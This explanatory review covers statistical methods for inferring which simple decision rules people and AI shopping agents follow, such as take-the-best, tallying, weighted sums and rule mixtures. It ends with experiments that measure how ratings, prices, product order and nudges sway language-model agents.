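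With three possible starting chances and seven possible results (from no Ns to six), there were 21 situations. A rule picks one of two cages in each situation, so there are 2²¹, or about two million, possible rules. El-Gamal and Grether kept only rules with a cutoff for each starting chance, such as "choose A if there are more than four Ns". A cutoff can take eight values, so there are 8³ = 512 such rules.

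The correct method is Bayes's rule, which multiplies the starting odds by the strength of the evidence. Four Ns and two Gs are about 1.4 times as likely to come from cage A as from cage B. If the starting chance of A is 1/3, the odds are 1 to 2, and multiplying them by 1.4 gives 0.7 to 1, so B is still the better answer. With five Ns, the odds are 1.4 to 1 in favour of A, so the cutoff is four. For the other two starting chances, the cutoffs are three and two. El-Gamal and Grether write these three cutoffs as the rule 432. Someone who ignores the starting chance and asks only which cage the sample resembles follows 333, the *representativeness* rule. A *conservative* chooser, who gives the starting chance too much weight, might follow 531.

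To find the best set of, say, two rules, the procedure goes through every possible pair of rules. For each pair, it assigns every student to whichever of the two fits that student's choices better, and multiplies the students' likelihoods together. The pair with the highest total wins. Adding rules always improves the fit, and with 257 rules every student could have their own. El-Gamal and Grether therefore chose the number of rules, *k*, that maximises

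ln L − 3k ln 8 − k ln 2 − n ln k

where *n* is the number of students. The first penalty reflects the number of ways to pick *k* rules from the 512, the second makes larger values of *k* less probable from the start, and the third reflects the number of ways to assign the students to the rules. For all 257 students, a second rule raised ln L by about 281 and the penalty by 185, so it was worth having. A third raised ln L by only 98 and the penalty by 111.

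The two rules were Bayes's rule, assigned to 162 students, and representativeness, assigned to 95. When the researchers made the procedure use three rules, the third was the conservative rule 531. They concluded that the answer to "are experimental subjects Bayesian?" is no, but that Bayes's rule is the single rule subjects were most likely to use.

The evidence for this split is limited because only 1,025 of the 4,520 decisions can distinguish rule 432 from rule 333. The two rules disagree in just two of the 21 situations: four Ns when the chance of A is 1/3, and three Ns when it is 2/3. The students followed Bayes's rule in 60% of these decisions. El-Gamal and Grether acknowledge that the experiment was not designed for this analysis and that they would have preferred more starting chances and more draws. In their simulations, the procedure misclassified about 15% of artificial students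 who followed Bayes's rule and made a similar number of decisions.

### Errors in easy and hard cases

El-Gamal and Grether assumed that students sometimes guess, and that they guess equally often whether the evidence is overwhelming or balanced. Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, reanalysed most of the data and found this implausible. They gave each chooser a belief about the cages,

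log odds of A = b₀ + b₁ × (evidence from the draws) + b₂ × (starting odds)

with the evidence and the starting odds also in logarithms, and they made errors more common when the belief was close to 50%. Bayes's rule corresponds to b₀ = 0 and b₁ = b₂ = 1. This model has four adjustable quantities, the same number as the cutoff model with a single rule, and it fitted the choices much better.

With three rules, El-Gamal and Grether assigned 47% of the students to Bayes's rule and 36% to representativeness. When Mu and colleagues allowed three types of student, they instead found that about half gave the draws too much weight, as in representativeness, and only 21% gave the draws and the starting odds roughly equal weight.

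Part of this disagreement is about labels. Across all students, Mu and colleagues estimated a weight of 2.38 on the draws and 1.86 on the starting odds, which they describe as representativeness. But a student with those weights who made no errors would make exactly the choices that Bayes's rule prescribes. With six draws and these three starting chances, the weight on the draws can be almost twice the weight on the starting odds without moving any cutoff. No item in the experiment could distinguish a mild bias from no bias.

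Mu and colleagues also ran a later version of the experiment on three older models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They treated each model's different temperature settings, which control how random its word choices are, as different subjects. The analysis sorted the GPT-3.5 subjects into two types, and the less erratic type had an average temperature of 0.43, about half that of the other. This is a useful check on the method because the researchers had set the temperatures themselves, and the analysis partly recovered them from the choices.

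Temperature also affects how much a researcher learns from repeating a trial. At a temperature near zero, an agent that sees the same two kettles ten times will usually buy the same one each time, so the last nine purchases add very little. It is better to change details that shouldn't matter, such as the brand names and the order of the listings. If the choices then vary, the agent may be responding systematically to one of those details, so it isn't safe to treat all the variation as random error.

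### Decision times, confidence and lookups

Two rules that lead to the same choices may still differ in how long they take. Someone who follows take-the-best should be slower when the ratings tie, because they have to check another cue. Someone who tallies or computes a weighted sum always uses every cue, so they should take about the same time on every pair. The chooser's confidence should depend on the reliability of the cue that settled the choice if they follow take-the-best, and on how far apart the totals are if they use either of the other two rules.

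Glöckner combined all three kinds of evidence in his *multiple-measure maximum likelihood* method. For each type of item *i*, a rule predicts a relative decision time *tᵢ*. The expected time, on a logarithmic scale, is

μᵢ = μ + R × tᵢ

where μ is the person's average and *R* is the size of the effect, both estimated from the data. Actual times vary around μᵢ in a bell curve, and the method treats confidence ratings in the same way. Multiplying the likelihoods of the choices, times and ratings gives one total for each rule.

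Glöckner tested how well a rule can be inferred from choices alone, using simulated people who made 60 choices each. With an error rate of 25%, classifying them by their choices correctly identified 79% of those who tallied and 61% of those who guessed. Adding decision times and confidence raised these figures to 94% and 83%.

The method could also separate the weighted sum from an intuitive process that makes the same choices but takes longer when the cues conflict. This worked only when the effects were large. With 60 choices, the slowest and fastest items had to differ by about one standard deviation of the decision times. With smaller differences, the method tended to favour the rule that predicted no difference.

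Decision time has no close equivalent in a language model. A standard model does roughly the same amount of computation for each piece of text it generates, so response time depends mostly on the length of the response and how busy the servers are. The length of the model's written reasoning is an imperfect substitute, because a model can write three paragraphs about return policies without using those policies to make its choice.

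Confidence has a better equivalent, which is the probability a model assigns to each answer before it outputs "A" or "B". Some developers make these probabilities available, and Sasaki and colleagues used a measure of this kind in their study of length comparisons. If the probabilities aren't available, a researcher can repeat the purchase at a higher temperature and count how often the model chooses each kettle. If the model reasons first, though, the probability just before the answer mostly reflects a decision it already made in its written reasoning.

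*Process tracing* means recording which information a person looks up, and in what order. Psychologists often put each fact behind a card on a screen and have people click to reveal it. Someone who follows take-the-best should compare both products on one cue at a time, whereas someone who tallies should read everything about one product before moving to the other. Glöckner objects that the cards change what people do, because clicking forces them to take in facts one at a time and so prevents them from forming a quick overall impression.

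An agent that browses the web produces a similar record, since its developers can log every page it opens and every search it makes. If it orders a kettle without opening the page on returns, and the return period appears nowhere else, the return period didn't affect the choice. But opening a page doesn't prove that the agent used what was on it, and when one page shows every cue, the log doesn't show which ones the agent used. A researcher can put the cues on separate pages, but then Glöckner's objection applies to the agent as well. It might follow take-the-best when it has to open a page for each fact, and something else when it sees the whole listing.

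### When the true rule isn't on the list

The most serious problem with the method is that it picks a winner from the candidates even when the true rule is not among them. Moshagen and Hilbig simulated 1,000 people who compared the options cue by cue and chose the first one to collect three points in its favour. This rule was not among the candidates, which were take-the-best, tallying and a weighted sum. The method still classified about 85% of these people, roughly half as using take-the-best and half as using a weighted sum. The usual measure of confidence, the evidence for the best candidate over the second best, did not reveal the errors, because it passed the conventional threshold of 3 in more than 99% of cases.

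Their remedy is to test whether each rule fits at all before asking which fits best. The test compares the observed number of each kind of choice, O, with the number that the rule leads us to expect, E, and adds up the results:

G² = 2 Σ O ln(O / E)

A large G² means that the errors are too uneven to be random. With this test, the method left unclassified 95.5% of the simulated people who followed none of the candidate rules. It also wrongly rejected only between 6% and 10% of those who did follow one.

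The test can detect that the agent's rule is missing from the candidates only if that rule and the best-fitting candidate predict different choices for some items. Suppose an agent buys whichever kettle has the longer return period and guesses if they are equal. It always buys Kettle B in pair 4 of the table and guesses in pair 5. Tallying predicts the same behavior, so it fits best and passes the test, even though the agent never looks at the rating or the price.

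The mistake shows up in pair 1, where all three candidates predict Kettle A but the agent buys Kettle B. If the agent sees pairs 1 and 4 twenty times each and buys Kettle B every time, tallying predicts one pair correctly and the other incorrectly. Tallying's estimated error rate is then 0.5, so we would expect 10 purchases of Kettle B from each pair instead of 20. G² is about 55, well above the usual threshold of 3.8 for rejecting a rule in this case. A good set of items therefore includes some on which all the candidates agree, even though these items can't distinguish between the candidates.

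A very flexible rule can also fit choices it did not produce. The BIC penalises flexibility by counting the quantities to be estimated, which is a crude measure. Davis-Stober and Brown (2011), in *A shift in strategy or "error"?*, compare two versions of one rule, the first allowing errors up to 3% of the time and the second up to 20%. Each has one quantity to estimate, so the BIC penalises them equally, but the second can fit many more patterns of choice. They instead use *normalized maximum likelihood*, which divides a rule's best likelihood for the actual choices by the sum of its best likelihoods for every possible set of choices.

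For example, suppose an agent buys twice from pair 4, and the candidate rules are guessing and take-the-best with any error rate up to 50%. The agent's purchases could match take-the-best twice, once or not at all. Guessing gives these results probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 1. If its error rate is adjusted to fit each result, take-the-best gives them probabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 1.75. Each rule's score is its probability for the observed result divided by its total. If both purchases match, take-the-best scores 1/1.75, or 0.57, and guessing scores 0.25. If only one matches, the two rules fit equally well, but guessing scores 0.5 and take-the-best scores 0.29 because its adjustable error rate gives it a larger total.

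Davis-Stober and Brown argue that this approach doesn't require any candidate to be true, since its aim is to find the most efficient description of the choices. That is a fair reply if the goal is only to predict choices. The approach can also score mixtures, in which a person switches between rules, but the result still has to come from the list of candidates. An efficient description of the wrong rule is little help to a buyer who wants to know why the agent prefers certain kettles.

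The choice of penalty can also determine which of two similar rules a person is classified as using. Heck (2017) classified 104 people using two versions of the weighted sum, one with a constant error rate and one with a varying error rate. Normalized maximum likelihood assigned 46% of people to the constant version and 32% to the varying one. The Bayes factor, another standard measure, assigned 32% to the constant version and 46% to the varying one. Both measures assigned 78% of people to a weighted sum and only 9% to take-the-best, so the broad conclusion was the same.

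Another reply is to make the list longer, as El-Gamal and Grether did with their 512 rules. But even a long list can leave out the right rule, and one that contains only sensible rules will miss an agent that does something strange. Mu and colleagues found that their model predicted GPT-3.5's choices poorly on a new version of the cage task. In every rule their model allows, stronger evidence for a cage makes that cage a more likely choice, but GPT-3.5 didn't behave so consistently.

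A researcher could do without a list of candidate rules if there were only three cues, each favouring either kettle or neither. There are only 13 different pairs to test, if we ignore which kettle is called A, and the agent's choices from all 13 would describe its behaviour completely. With ten cues there are 29,524 pairs, before we consider the size of each difference or the wording of the descriptions. For realistic listings, someone has to propose candidate rules, or a computer has to search for them.

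## What if an agent switches between rules, or several rules fit its choices?

The usual methods for inferring a rule from choices assume that an agent follows one rule and departs from it only by mistake. But an agent could go by rating when kettles are cheap and by price when they are expensive. Its choices could also fit several rules equally well, since the higher-rated kettle is often the better deal too. Economists have methods for estimating how much weight each of several rules carries, and for checking whether a few rules really summarise someone's choices.

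### Errors or switching?

Davis-Stober and Brown give the example of a diner who orders the cheapest dish on some days and chooses by quality on others. If we fitted a single rule to this diner's orders, we would count many deliberate choices as errors. In a *mixture* model, we instead assume that the chooser picks a rule at random each time, with fixed probabilities, and applies it without mistakes.

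We can tell errors from switching by testing the agent on pairs where the rules agree. In our original pair, take-the-best recommends Kettle A and tallying recommends Kettle B. An agent that buys Kettle B 30% of the time might be following take-the-best with a 30% error rate, or it might be using tallying for 30% of its purchases. To find out which, we can offer it a pair in which Kettle A has the better rating and the lower price, so that both rules recommend Kettle A. An agent making errors would still buy Kettle B 30% of the time, while one switching between the rules would never buy it.

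Switching between rules can also make an agent look more inconsistent than any one of its rules would. Davis-Stober and Brown reanalysed a 1969 experiment in which the psychologist Amos Tversky looked for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A mixture of non-circular rules best fitted the choices of six of the eight people. For the other two, the best fit was a single circular rule with errors up to 20% of the time.

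### Choosing a rule instead of an act

Economists traditionally assume that a rational person picks the best available act in every situation. Robert Aumann (2008), in *Rule-rationality versus act-rationality*, proposed that people instead adopt rules that do best on average over many similar situations, and follow them even in the occasional case where they do badly. *Rule Rationality* (Aumann, 2017) presents this idea as a way to reconcile Daniel Kahneman's work showing that people are irrational with Vernon Smith's work showing that they are rational, for which the two shared a Nobel Prize.

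A buyer who always takes the higher-rated kettle may choose well across a hundred purchases and still overpay badly when a seller charges $450 for it. On ordinary listings, this buyer may choose the same kettles as one who optimises every purchase. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to construct unusual cases like the $450 kettle.

Halevy and Mayraz (2024) tested whether people would rather follow a rule than decide case by case in *Identifying Rule-Based Rationality*. Their 324 participants came from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk (198) and the University of Melbourne's subject pool (126). Each person divided a budget among shares in two, three or six imaginary companies. Every company had the same chance of being the single winner, and people earned money for each share they held in the winner. Buying only the cheapest shares gives the highest average payoff, while buying the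 same number of shares in every company gives the highest guaranteed payoff.

People worked on 30 investment problems. They solved ten by hand, with a slider for each company. For another ten, they built a single rule, which the computer applied to all ten. The rule set how many companies to invest in, whether to buy equal numbers of shares or spend equal amounts, and whether to hold a minimum number of shares in every company. For the last ten, they could use either method. The rule builder could produce only some of the possible portfolios, so anyone who knew which portfolio they wanted in each problem should have preferred the sliders, but 67% chose to use a rule.

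Economists often describe choices with a *utility function*, which gives every portfolio a score, and assume that people buy the highest-scoring one they can afford. Halevy and Mayraz report that for 72% of the people who chose the rule builder, no simple utility function matches their rule. They count only two rules as having a match: spending everything on the cheapest company and spending the same amount on every company. But they note that an infinitely cautious investor would buy the same number of shares in every company. If we count that rule as a match too, the figure falls to about 54%.

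A few of the possible rules don't fit any utility function. Suppose an investor with a budget of 450 buys an equal number of shares in each company whose share price is at most twice the lowest. At prices of 6, 12 and 14, the investor buys 25 shares in each of the first two companies. At prices of 8, 9 and 16, the investor buys about 13.6 shares in each of the three. The second portfolio would have cost 436 at the first prices, and the first would have cost 425 at the second prices. Since the investor could have afforded the other portfolio with money to spare each time, no fixed ranking of portfolios can explain both choices.

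People don't seem to choose a rule simply to save effort. If they did, they should choose it more often when there are more companies, because the sliders then take longer to use and people make less consistent choices with them, while the rule builder still takes about a minute. The share who chose a rule hardly changed, at 68% with two companies, 64% with three and 70% with six. It also made no difference whether people could reuse their earlier rule or had to design a new one.

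But the overall figure depends heavily on who took part. 79% of the Mechanical Turk participants chose a rule, compared with 49% of the Melbourne group. People who said they could use the rule builder well were much more likely to choose it, so some of the others may have avoided it because they found it confusing.

### A model of switching between rules

People who used the rule builder told the researchers which rule they wanted, but researchers usually have only the choices. In *A Random Rule Model*, Seror (2026) estimates the weight of each rule from how often people choose each option, and lets these weights depend on the *menu*, the set of options on offer.

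For each menu, every rule on a fixed list either recommends an option or abstains. A rule that compares return policies, for instance, abstains if the policies are the same. The weight of rule *f* depends on measurable features of the menu, *z*:

ω_f(z) = exp(α_f + β_f × z)

Here α_f sets the rule's weight when the features are zero, β_f sets how the weight changes with the features, and the exponential keeps the weight positive. For a choice between two kettles, the probability of choosing Kettle A is

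P(A) = (total weight of the rules that recommend A) / (total weight of the rules that recommend either kettle)

Suppose an agent uses three rules. "Take the higher-rated kettle" has a weight of 4, and "take the longer return period" has a weight of 2. The weight of "take the cheaper kettle" doubles with every $10 of difference in price, from 1 when the prices are almost equal to 2 at $10 and 4 at $20. (In the formula, α is 0 and β is 0.069 per dollar.)

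| Menu | Price gap | Rules that recommend A | Rules that recommend B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | Rating (4) | Price (2), returns (2) | 4/8 = 50% |
| 2 | $10 | Rating (4) | Price (2) | 4/6 = 67% |
| 3 | $10 | Rating (4), returns (2) | Price (2) | 6/8 = 75% |
| 4 | $20 | Rating (4) | Price (4), returns (2) | 4/10 = 40% |

In menu 2 the return policies are the same, so the returns rule favors no kettle and its weight isn't counted. In menu 4 each rule favors the same kettle as in menu 1, but the larger price gap gives the price rule more weight.

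### Recovering the weights

A researcher sees only the percentages and has to work back to the weights. The trick is to compare menus with the same features, so that the weights stay fixed and only the recommendations change. In menu 1 the agent chooses the two kettles equally often, so

rating = price + returns

In menu 3 the returns rule has changed sides. The agent now chooses Kettle A three times as often as Kettle B, so

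rating + returns = 3 × price

These two equations make the rating rule's weight twice that of each of the others, which matches the weights of 4, 2 and 2. The equations give only the ratios, because doubling every weight would leave the choices unchanged.

Seror proves that the same method works for any number of rules. With *F* rules, the menus must give *F* − 1 independent equations. For example, if the cheaper kettle always had the longer return period, the price and returns rules would pick the same kettle every time, and the researcher could learn only their combined weight.

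The researcher then repeats the exercise at a different price gap. At $20 the weights are 4, 4 and 2, so the price rule's weight has doubled relative to the rating rule's, and this change gives β. With *d* features instead of one, the researcher needs at least *d* + 1 suitably different settings. Unlike the first step, this one assumes that the exponential formula is correct.

### Twelve rules for choosing lotteries

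Seror applied the model to 9,831 menus from choices13k, a large collection of choices that people made online between two lotteries. The aim was to predict how often people chose the left-hand lottery in each menu.

The list has twelve rules. Four compare a single feature of the lotteries, such as the worst payoff or the most likely one. Two *salience* rules are based on the most striking differences between payoffs, two rules minimise regret about the payoff not chosen, and two avoid disappointment relative to the most likely payoff. Of the last two, one always chooses the left-hand lottery and the other always chooses the right-hand one. Seror calls these *attention* rules because they represent someone who considers only one side.

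For each of 50 random splits, Seror fitted the weights to 90% of the menus and predicted choices on the rest. Seror also applied the fitted models, unchanged, to 180 menus from a separate experiment, CPC18, with 686 different people. The table gives the average squared error.

| Model | choices13k | CPC18 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of Theories | 0.0114 | 0.0943 |
| Random Rule Model | 0.0117 | 0.0148 |
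| Context-dependent network | 0.0134 | 0.0173 |
| Neural expected utility | 0.0222 | 0.0318 |

Neural expected utility uses a neural network to learn the utility of each amount of money and scores each lottery by its average utility. The context-dependent network predicts the choice directly from the descriptions of both lotteries. The Mixture of Theories uses neural networks to select among several utility functions and several ways of distorting probabilities.

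An error of 0.0117 means that a typical prediction misses by about 11 percentage points, compared with 15 for neural expected utility. On choices13k, twelve crude rules do almost as well as the best of these networks. On CPC18, the Random Rule Model typically misses by 12 points and the Mixture of Theories by 31, which suggests that much of what the Mixture of Theories had learned was specific to choices13k.

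The estimated weights also changed with the menu of lotteries. One of the regret rules had its highest weight when the lotteries were easy to compare and almost none when they involved complicated trade-offs. The main salience rule and the attention rules gained weight as the trade-offs became more complex.

The weights are less convincing than the predictions. The two attention rules have 54% of the total weight, and Seror acknowledges that some of this may be leftover prediction error that these rules absorb because they never abstain. Without these two rules, the error rises to 0.0201, which removes most of the advantage over neural expected utility. This is probably because the model must then predict a unanimous choice whenever the remaining rules agree, and people are rarely unanimous.

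Seror also estimated the weights with the two-step method from the worked example. That method gave the attention rules only 23% and raised the main salience rule from 9% to 23%. A statistical test rejected the exponential formula for most of the rules. The exact share of any one rule is therefore not very reliable.

A rule's weight is also a poor guide to how much the model's predictions depend on it. On an average menu, about six rules select the more popular lottery, so if one of them is missing, others can often account for the same choices. The second salience rule has only about 4% of the weight, yet removing it worsens the predictions as much as removing almost any other rule.

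Even perfectly estimated weights wouldn't show whether individual people switch between rules. If the rating rule accounts for 70% of kettle purchases and the price rule for 30%, each buyer might alternate between them, or 70% of buyers might always use the rating rule and the rest the price rule. The choices13k data combine many people's choices on each menu, so they can't be used to tell which is happening.

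### Completeness and restrictiveness

A list of rules can predict choices well either because it captures something real or because it is flexible enough to fit anything. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) explains two measures that help tell these apart.

*Completeness* is the share of the achievable improvement in prediction that a model delivers:

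Completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

The baseline is usually a naive prediction. If people have faced the same menus many times, researchers find the best achievable error by looking up how often people chose each option. Otherwise, they use a flexible machine-learning model to approximate it. A completeness near 1 means that a better formula won't help much, and that better predictions would require new information, such as how the shop displayed the kettles.

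Seror uses neural expected utility as the baseline and the Mixture of Theories as the best model. This gives the twelve rules a completeness of (0.0222 − 0.0117) / (0.0222 − 0.0114), or about 97%. But another flexible method, which combines many small decision trees, reached an error of 0.0096 on the same data. If we use that as the best achievable error, completeness falls to about 83%, so the rules still capture most of the improvement but miss about 17% of it rather than 3%.

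*Restrictiveness* measures how badly a model fits random data. Seror shuffled the choice frequencies among the menus, so that any remaining pattern was accidental, and refitted each model. The score is the model's error divided by the error of a constant prediction. A score of 1 means the model fits noise no better than a constant prediction does, and a score near 0 means it can fit almost anything. The Random Rule Model scored about 1.0 and the Mixture of Theories about 0.2.

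A model with few adjustable parameters can still be unrestrictive. Liang cites a popular version of prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and treat gains and losses differently. It predicts very accurately how people value simple two-outcome lotteries, but its restrictiveness for those lotteries is only 0.28, so the good fit is weak evidence that the theory is right.

If a list of candidate rules for kettle purchases had a separate rule for every brand, colour and seller, some combination would fit almost any purchase record. A researcher can check for this by shuffling the agent's purchases among the menus and fitting the rules again. If the rules fit the shuffled record nearly as well, the original fit is very little evidence that the agent follows them.

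### How few rules are enough?

Since several rules usually recommend the same option, a researcher could also ask how few rules would account for a set of choices. Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, measures this with the *Maximum Rule Concentration Index*. The method assigns every choice to one rule that recommends it. If *s_f* is the share of choices assigned to rule *f*, the concentration is the sum of the squared shares:

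Concentration = Σ s_f²

The index is the highest concentration of any permitted assignment. It equals 1 if a single rule fits every choice, and 0.5 if two rules have to split the choices equally.

Suppose an agent buys ten kettles, five from the left of the page and five from the right. "Always take the left one" and "always take the right one" are both on the list of rules, so we can assign five purchases to each, for a concentration of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. We would get the same concentration for any agent that chose each side equally often, even if it flipped a coin. If an agent chooses the left option with frequency α, these two rules give a concentration of α² + (1 − α)², which is the mechanical floor.

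Suppose "take the higher-rated kettle" fits seven of the ten purchases, and in the other three the agent bought the kettle on the left. If we assign seven purchases to the rating rule and three to the left-hand rule, the squared shares add up to 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. Only the 0.08 above the floor of 0.50 is evidence about ratings.

Seror calculated the index for the 686 people in CPC18, using eight rules and an average of 517 decisions per person. The index averaged 0.545. Dividing 1 by a person's index gives the equivalent number of equally used rules, which averaged 1.85. This number is low mainly because of the index's floor, which averaged 0.517, only 0.028 below the average index. The raw index therefore mostly reflects people choosing the left-hand lottery about half the time.

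The excess might also arise without any rules. Someone who weighs up payoffs and probabilities, with some random error, will often agree with simple rules by accident. Seror therefore fitted a conventional model of this kind to each person's choices and used it to simulate 500 sets of choices from the same menus. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of simulations with an index at least as high as the person's) / 501

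A p-value of 0.05 or less means the person's choices are more concentrated than the conventional model would normally produce. This was true of 61.5% of people when the model was cumulative prospect theory, a later version of prospect theory, and of 52.9% when it was BEAST, the leading model for predicting choices in experiments like this one.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. The simulations kept each person's set of lottery problems fixed. When Seror also drew the problems at random, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, the figure for cumulative prospect theory fell from 61.5% to 22.7%. Among the quarter of people with the lowest excess, whose index was no higher than the floor, about half still exceeded the benchmark. Seror attributes this to left–right patterns in their choices that the conventional model doesn't reproduce. A person can therefore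 pass the test without using a few simple rules.

The results were also weaker in two other experiments. The average excess was only 0.006 in CPC15, an earlier experiment, and 0.015 in a third, where 139 people made 70 choices each. In the third experiment, 14% of people exceeded the benchmark from cumulative prospect theory, but only 1.4% exceeded the benchmark from a model in which people judge payoffs as gains or losses from a personal reference point. We would expect at least 1.4% by chance, so the simple rules add very little to that model.

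In CPC18, the salience rule alone accounted for about 40% of the excess. Adding the rule for the most likely payoff raised this to 71%, and adding regret raised it to 82%. Seror cautions that these rules summarise the choices well but may not be the rules people use.

### Applying these methods to AI agents

Seror points out that the index isn't specific to lotteries. It needs only a list of rules and a record of choices, so a researcher could calculate it for an agent that buys kettles. The Random Rule Model would also apply to such an agent. Some problems with human data are easier to avoid with an agent.

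Hardly any two menus in choices13k had exactly the same features, so Seror had to group similar menus into 50 clusters and treat the weights within each as equal. With an agent, the researcher can keep the price gap at exactly $10 and change only the ratings and return policies. Repeating a menu is cheap as well. If an agent chooses each kettle about half the time, 25 purchases leave a standard error of 10 percentage points, and 1,000 purchases reduce it to 1.6. (This works only if the answers vary independently, which they won't if the agent's temperature is near zero.)

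The researcher can also run one model with the same instructions and a fresh conversation for every purchase. Any variation then comes from a single agent, so a 70–30 split can't reflect two kinds of buyer. To find out how much an attention rule matters, the researcher can swap the positions of the two kettles on the page. An agent that always takes the left one will change kettles each time they are swapped.

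Identifying the features that make the agent switch is harder. Seror used twelve features that matter in lotteries, such as the difference in average payoff. A shopping agent might change rules because the request contains the word "cheap" or because the reviews come first on the page. If the researcher leaves that feature out, a predictable switch looks random. A mixture of rules can also resemble a fixed order of cues. An agent that usually chooses by rating but sometimes by price will look much like one that follows take-the-best and makes mistakes.

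So far, these results describe only people. Halevy and Mayraz showed that many people prefer a rule even when they can decide case by case, but an agent may have no such preference. The weights from choices13k and the small core of rules in CPC18 come from human choices between lotteries, so they can't be used as estimates for an agent choosing between products. A researcher would need to write rules for those products and fit the weights to the agent's own purchases.

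## Which simple rules have been found in the choices of AI agents?

In shopping experiments, AI agents respond strongly to a few cues, mainly ratings, prices, product order and short persuasive messages. One small model chose the product it saw first about 94% of the time. For most other models, researchers have proposed a rule much like take-the-best, with rating as the first cue and price as the second. A weighted sum of the cues can also explain these results, and tests that vary the size of the price difference mostly support that explanation.

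### Shopping on altered web pages

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces ABxLab, a system that intercepts and edits web pages before an agent sees them. A researcher can use it to change a price or add a message in a realistic online shop and see whether the agent buys something else.

In each trial, the agent had two product pages open in separate browser tabs and was told to add the best product to the cart. The researchers used 50 pairs of similar products and wrote ten *nudges*, messages that might steer a choice without removing any options, such as "This product is a best seller!" They ran every pair with every nudge in three versions, with the nudge on neither product, on the first, or on the second, which gives 50 × 10 × 3 = 1,500 set-ups. They tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials, and 30 people made 50 choices each.

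The researchers then repeated the experiment using new pairs with equal ratings, and again using those pairs after editing the pages to make the prices equal too.

The table gives some of the effects in percentage points. If an agent chooses the higher-rated product 90% of the time and the lower-rated one 10% of the time, the effect of the rating is 80 points. If an agent always followed one cue, the effect of that cue would be 100 points.

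| | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Viewed first | Nudge | Nudge, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4 Mini | 81.2 | 12.4 | 55.5 | 11.1 | 8.5 | 38.5 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 13.4 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 16.7 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | −9.2 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
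| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 88.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | – | 4.0 | 9.9 | – |

In 14 of the 17 models, a higher rating made a product roughly 30 to 80 percentage points more likely to be chosen, compared with 5 points in people. The most effective nudge described a product as the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site.

GPT-4.1 Nano followed the simplest rule. It chose the first product it viewed almost every time, and ratings, prices and nudges made hardly any difference. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the second product it viewed, by 35 points. Several other models also favoured the second product when ratings and prices were equal, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 47 points.

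The comparison with people is less certain than it appears in the table. Only the nudges had a statistically significant effect on people, and with 30 participants, the true effect of ratings could be well above 5 points.

The researchers also compared products whose ratings already differed instead of changing the ratings, and a product with a better rating may have other advantages, such as a better description. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, avoided this problem by showing agents a page of eight products and randomly changing each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges. Ratings did cause some of the agents' choices. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, an extra 0.1 of a star raised that chance to 15.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, 16.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20.3% with GPT-4.1.

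Position also affected choices in this experiment. All three models favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it. An instruction to ignore position barely reduced these effects. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, but the model switched to the top row when Google updated it, so a rule found in one version of a model may not hold in the next.

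### Do the agents follow take-the-best?

Cherep and colleagues infer that agents use "hierarchical decision rules", choosing by rating if the ratings differ, by price if the ratings tie, and by a nudge if both tie. This is take-the-best with three cues. The main evidence is that a cue has a much larger effect once the cues above it are equal. Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the cheaper product rose from 30.2 to 93.2 points when the ratings were equal. The effect of nudges on o3 rose from 18.7 to 48.4 points when the researchers made the prices equal as well as the ratings.

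The result for nudges is easier to interpret than the result for price because it compares the same products before and after the change in price. The result for price compares different sets of products. The products in each original pair were neighbours in a list sorted by price, whereas products with equal ratings could be up to ten places apart. The price gaps between products with equal ratings may therefore have been larger, which could explain part of the increase.

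A weighted sum also predicts this kind of increase. Suppose an agent adds up the weights of the cues that favour product A and subtracts the weights of those that favour product B. If the result is *S*, the agent chooses A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose the rating has a weight of 3, the price has a weight of 1.25, and the higher-rated product is also the cheaper one in half of the pairs. When the cues agree, *S* is 4.25 and the agent chooses the product that is both higher-rated and cheaper 98.6% of the time. When they conflict, *S* is 1.75 and the agent chooses the higher-rated product 85.2% of the time. On average, it chooses the higher-rated product 91.9% of the time and the cheaper one 56.7% of the time, so the effect is 84 percentage points for the rating and 13 for the price.

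If the ratings are equal, only the price is left. *S* is then 1.25, and the agent chooses the cheaper product 77.7% of the time, an effect of 55 points. The effect of the price has quadrupled, although its weight is the same as before. These three figures are close to those for o4 Mini, and a different pair of weights comes close to those for Llama 4 Maverick:

| | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings |
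|---|---|---|---|
| o4 Mini | 81.2 | 12.4 | 55.5 |
| Weighted sum (3 and 1.25) | 83.8 | 13.4 | 55.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 |
| Weighted sum (4 and 3.4) | 64.5 | 35.4 | 93.5 |

Given this calculation, the jump in the price effect is not evidence for a hierarchy. But the calculation doesn't prove that either model computes a weighted sum. Two weights will usually come close to at least two of the three figures, so each fit tests only one figure. The calculation also assumes that every original pair differed in both rating and price.

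Llama 4 Maverick is a poor example of take-the-best. An agent that followed the rule would ignore price whenever the ratings differed, yet price had an effect of 30 points in the original pairs. Take-the-best would use price in any pairs with equal ratings, but such pairs probably don't explain the whole effect, because o3 was given the same pairs and also relied heavily on price when ratings were equal, yet its price effect was only half as large. The weights in the table suggest that price influences Llama 4 Maverick's choices almost as much as ratings do.

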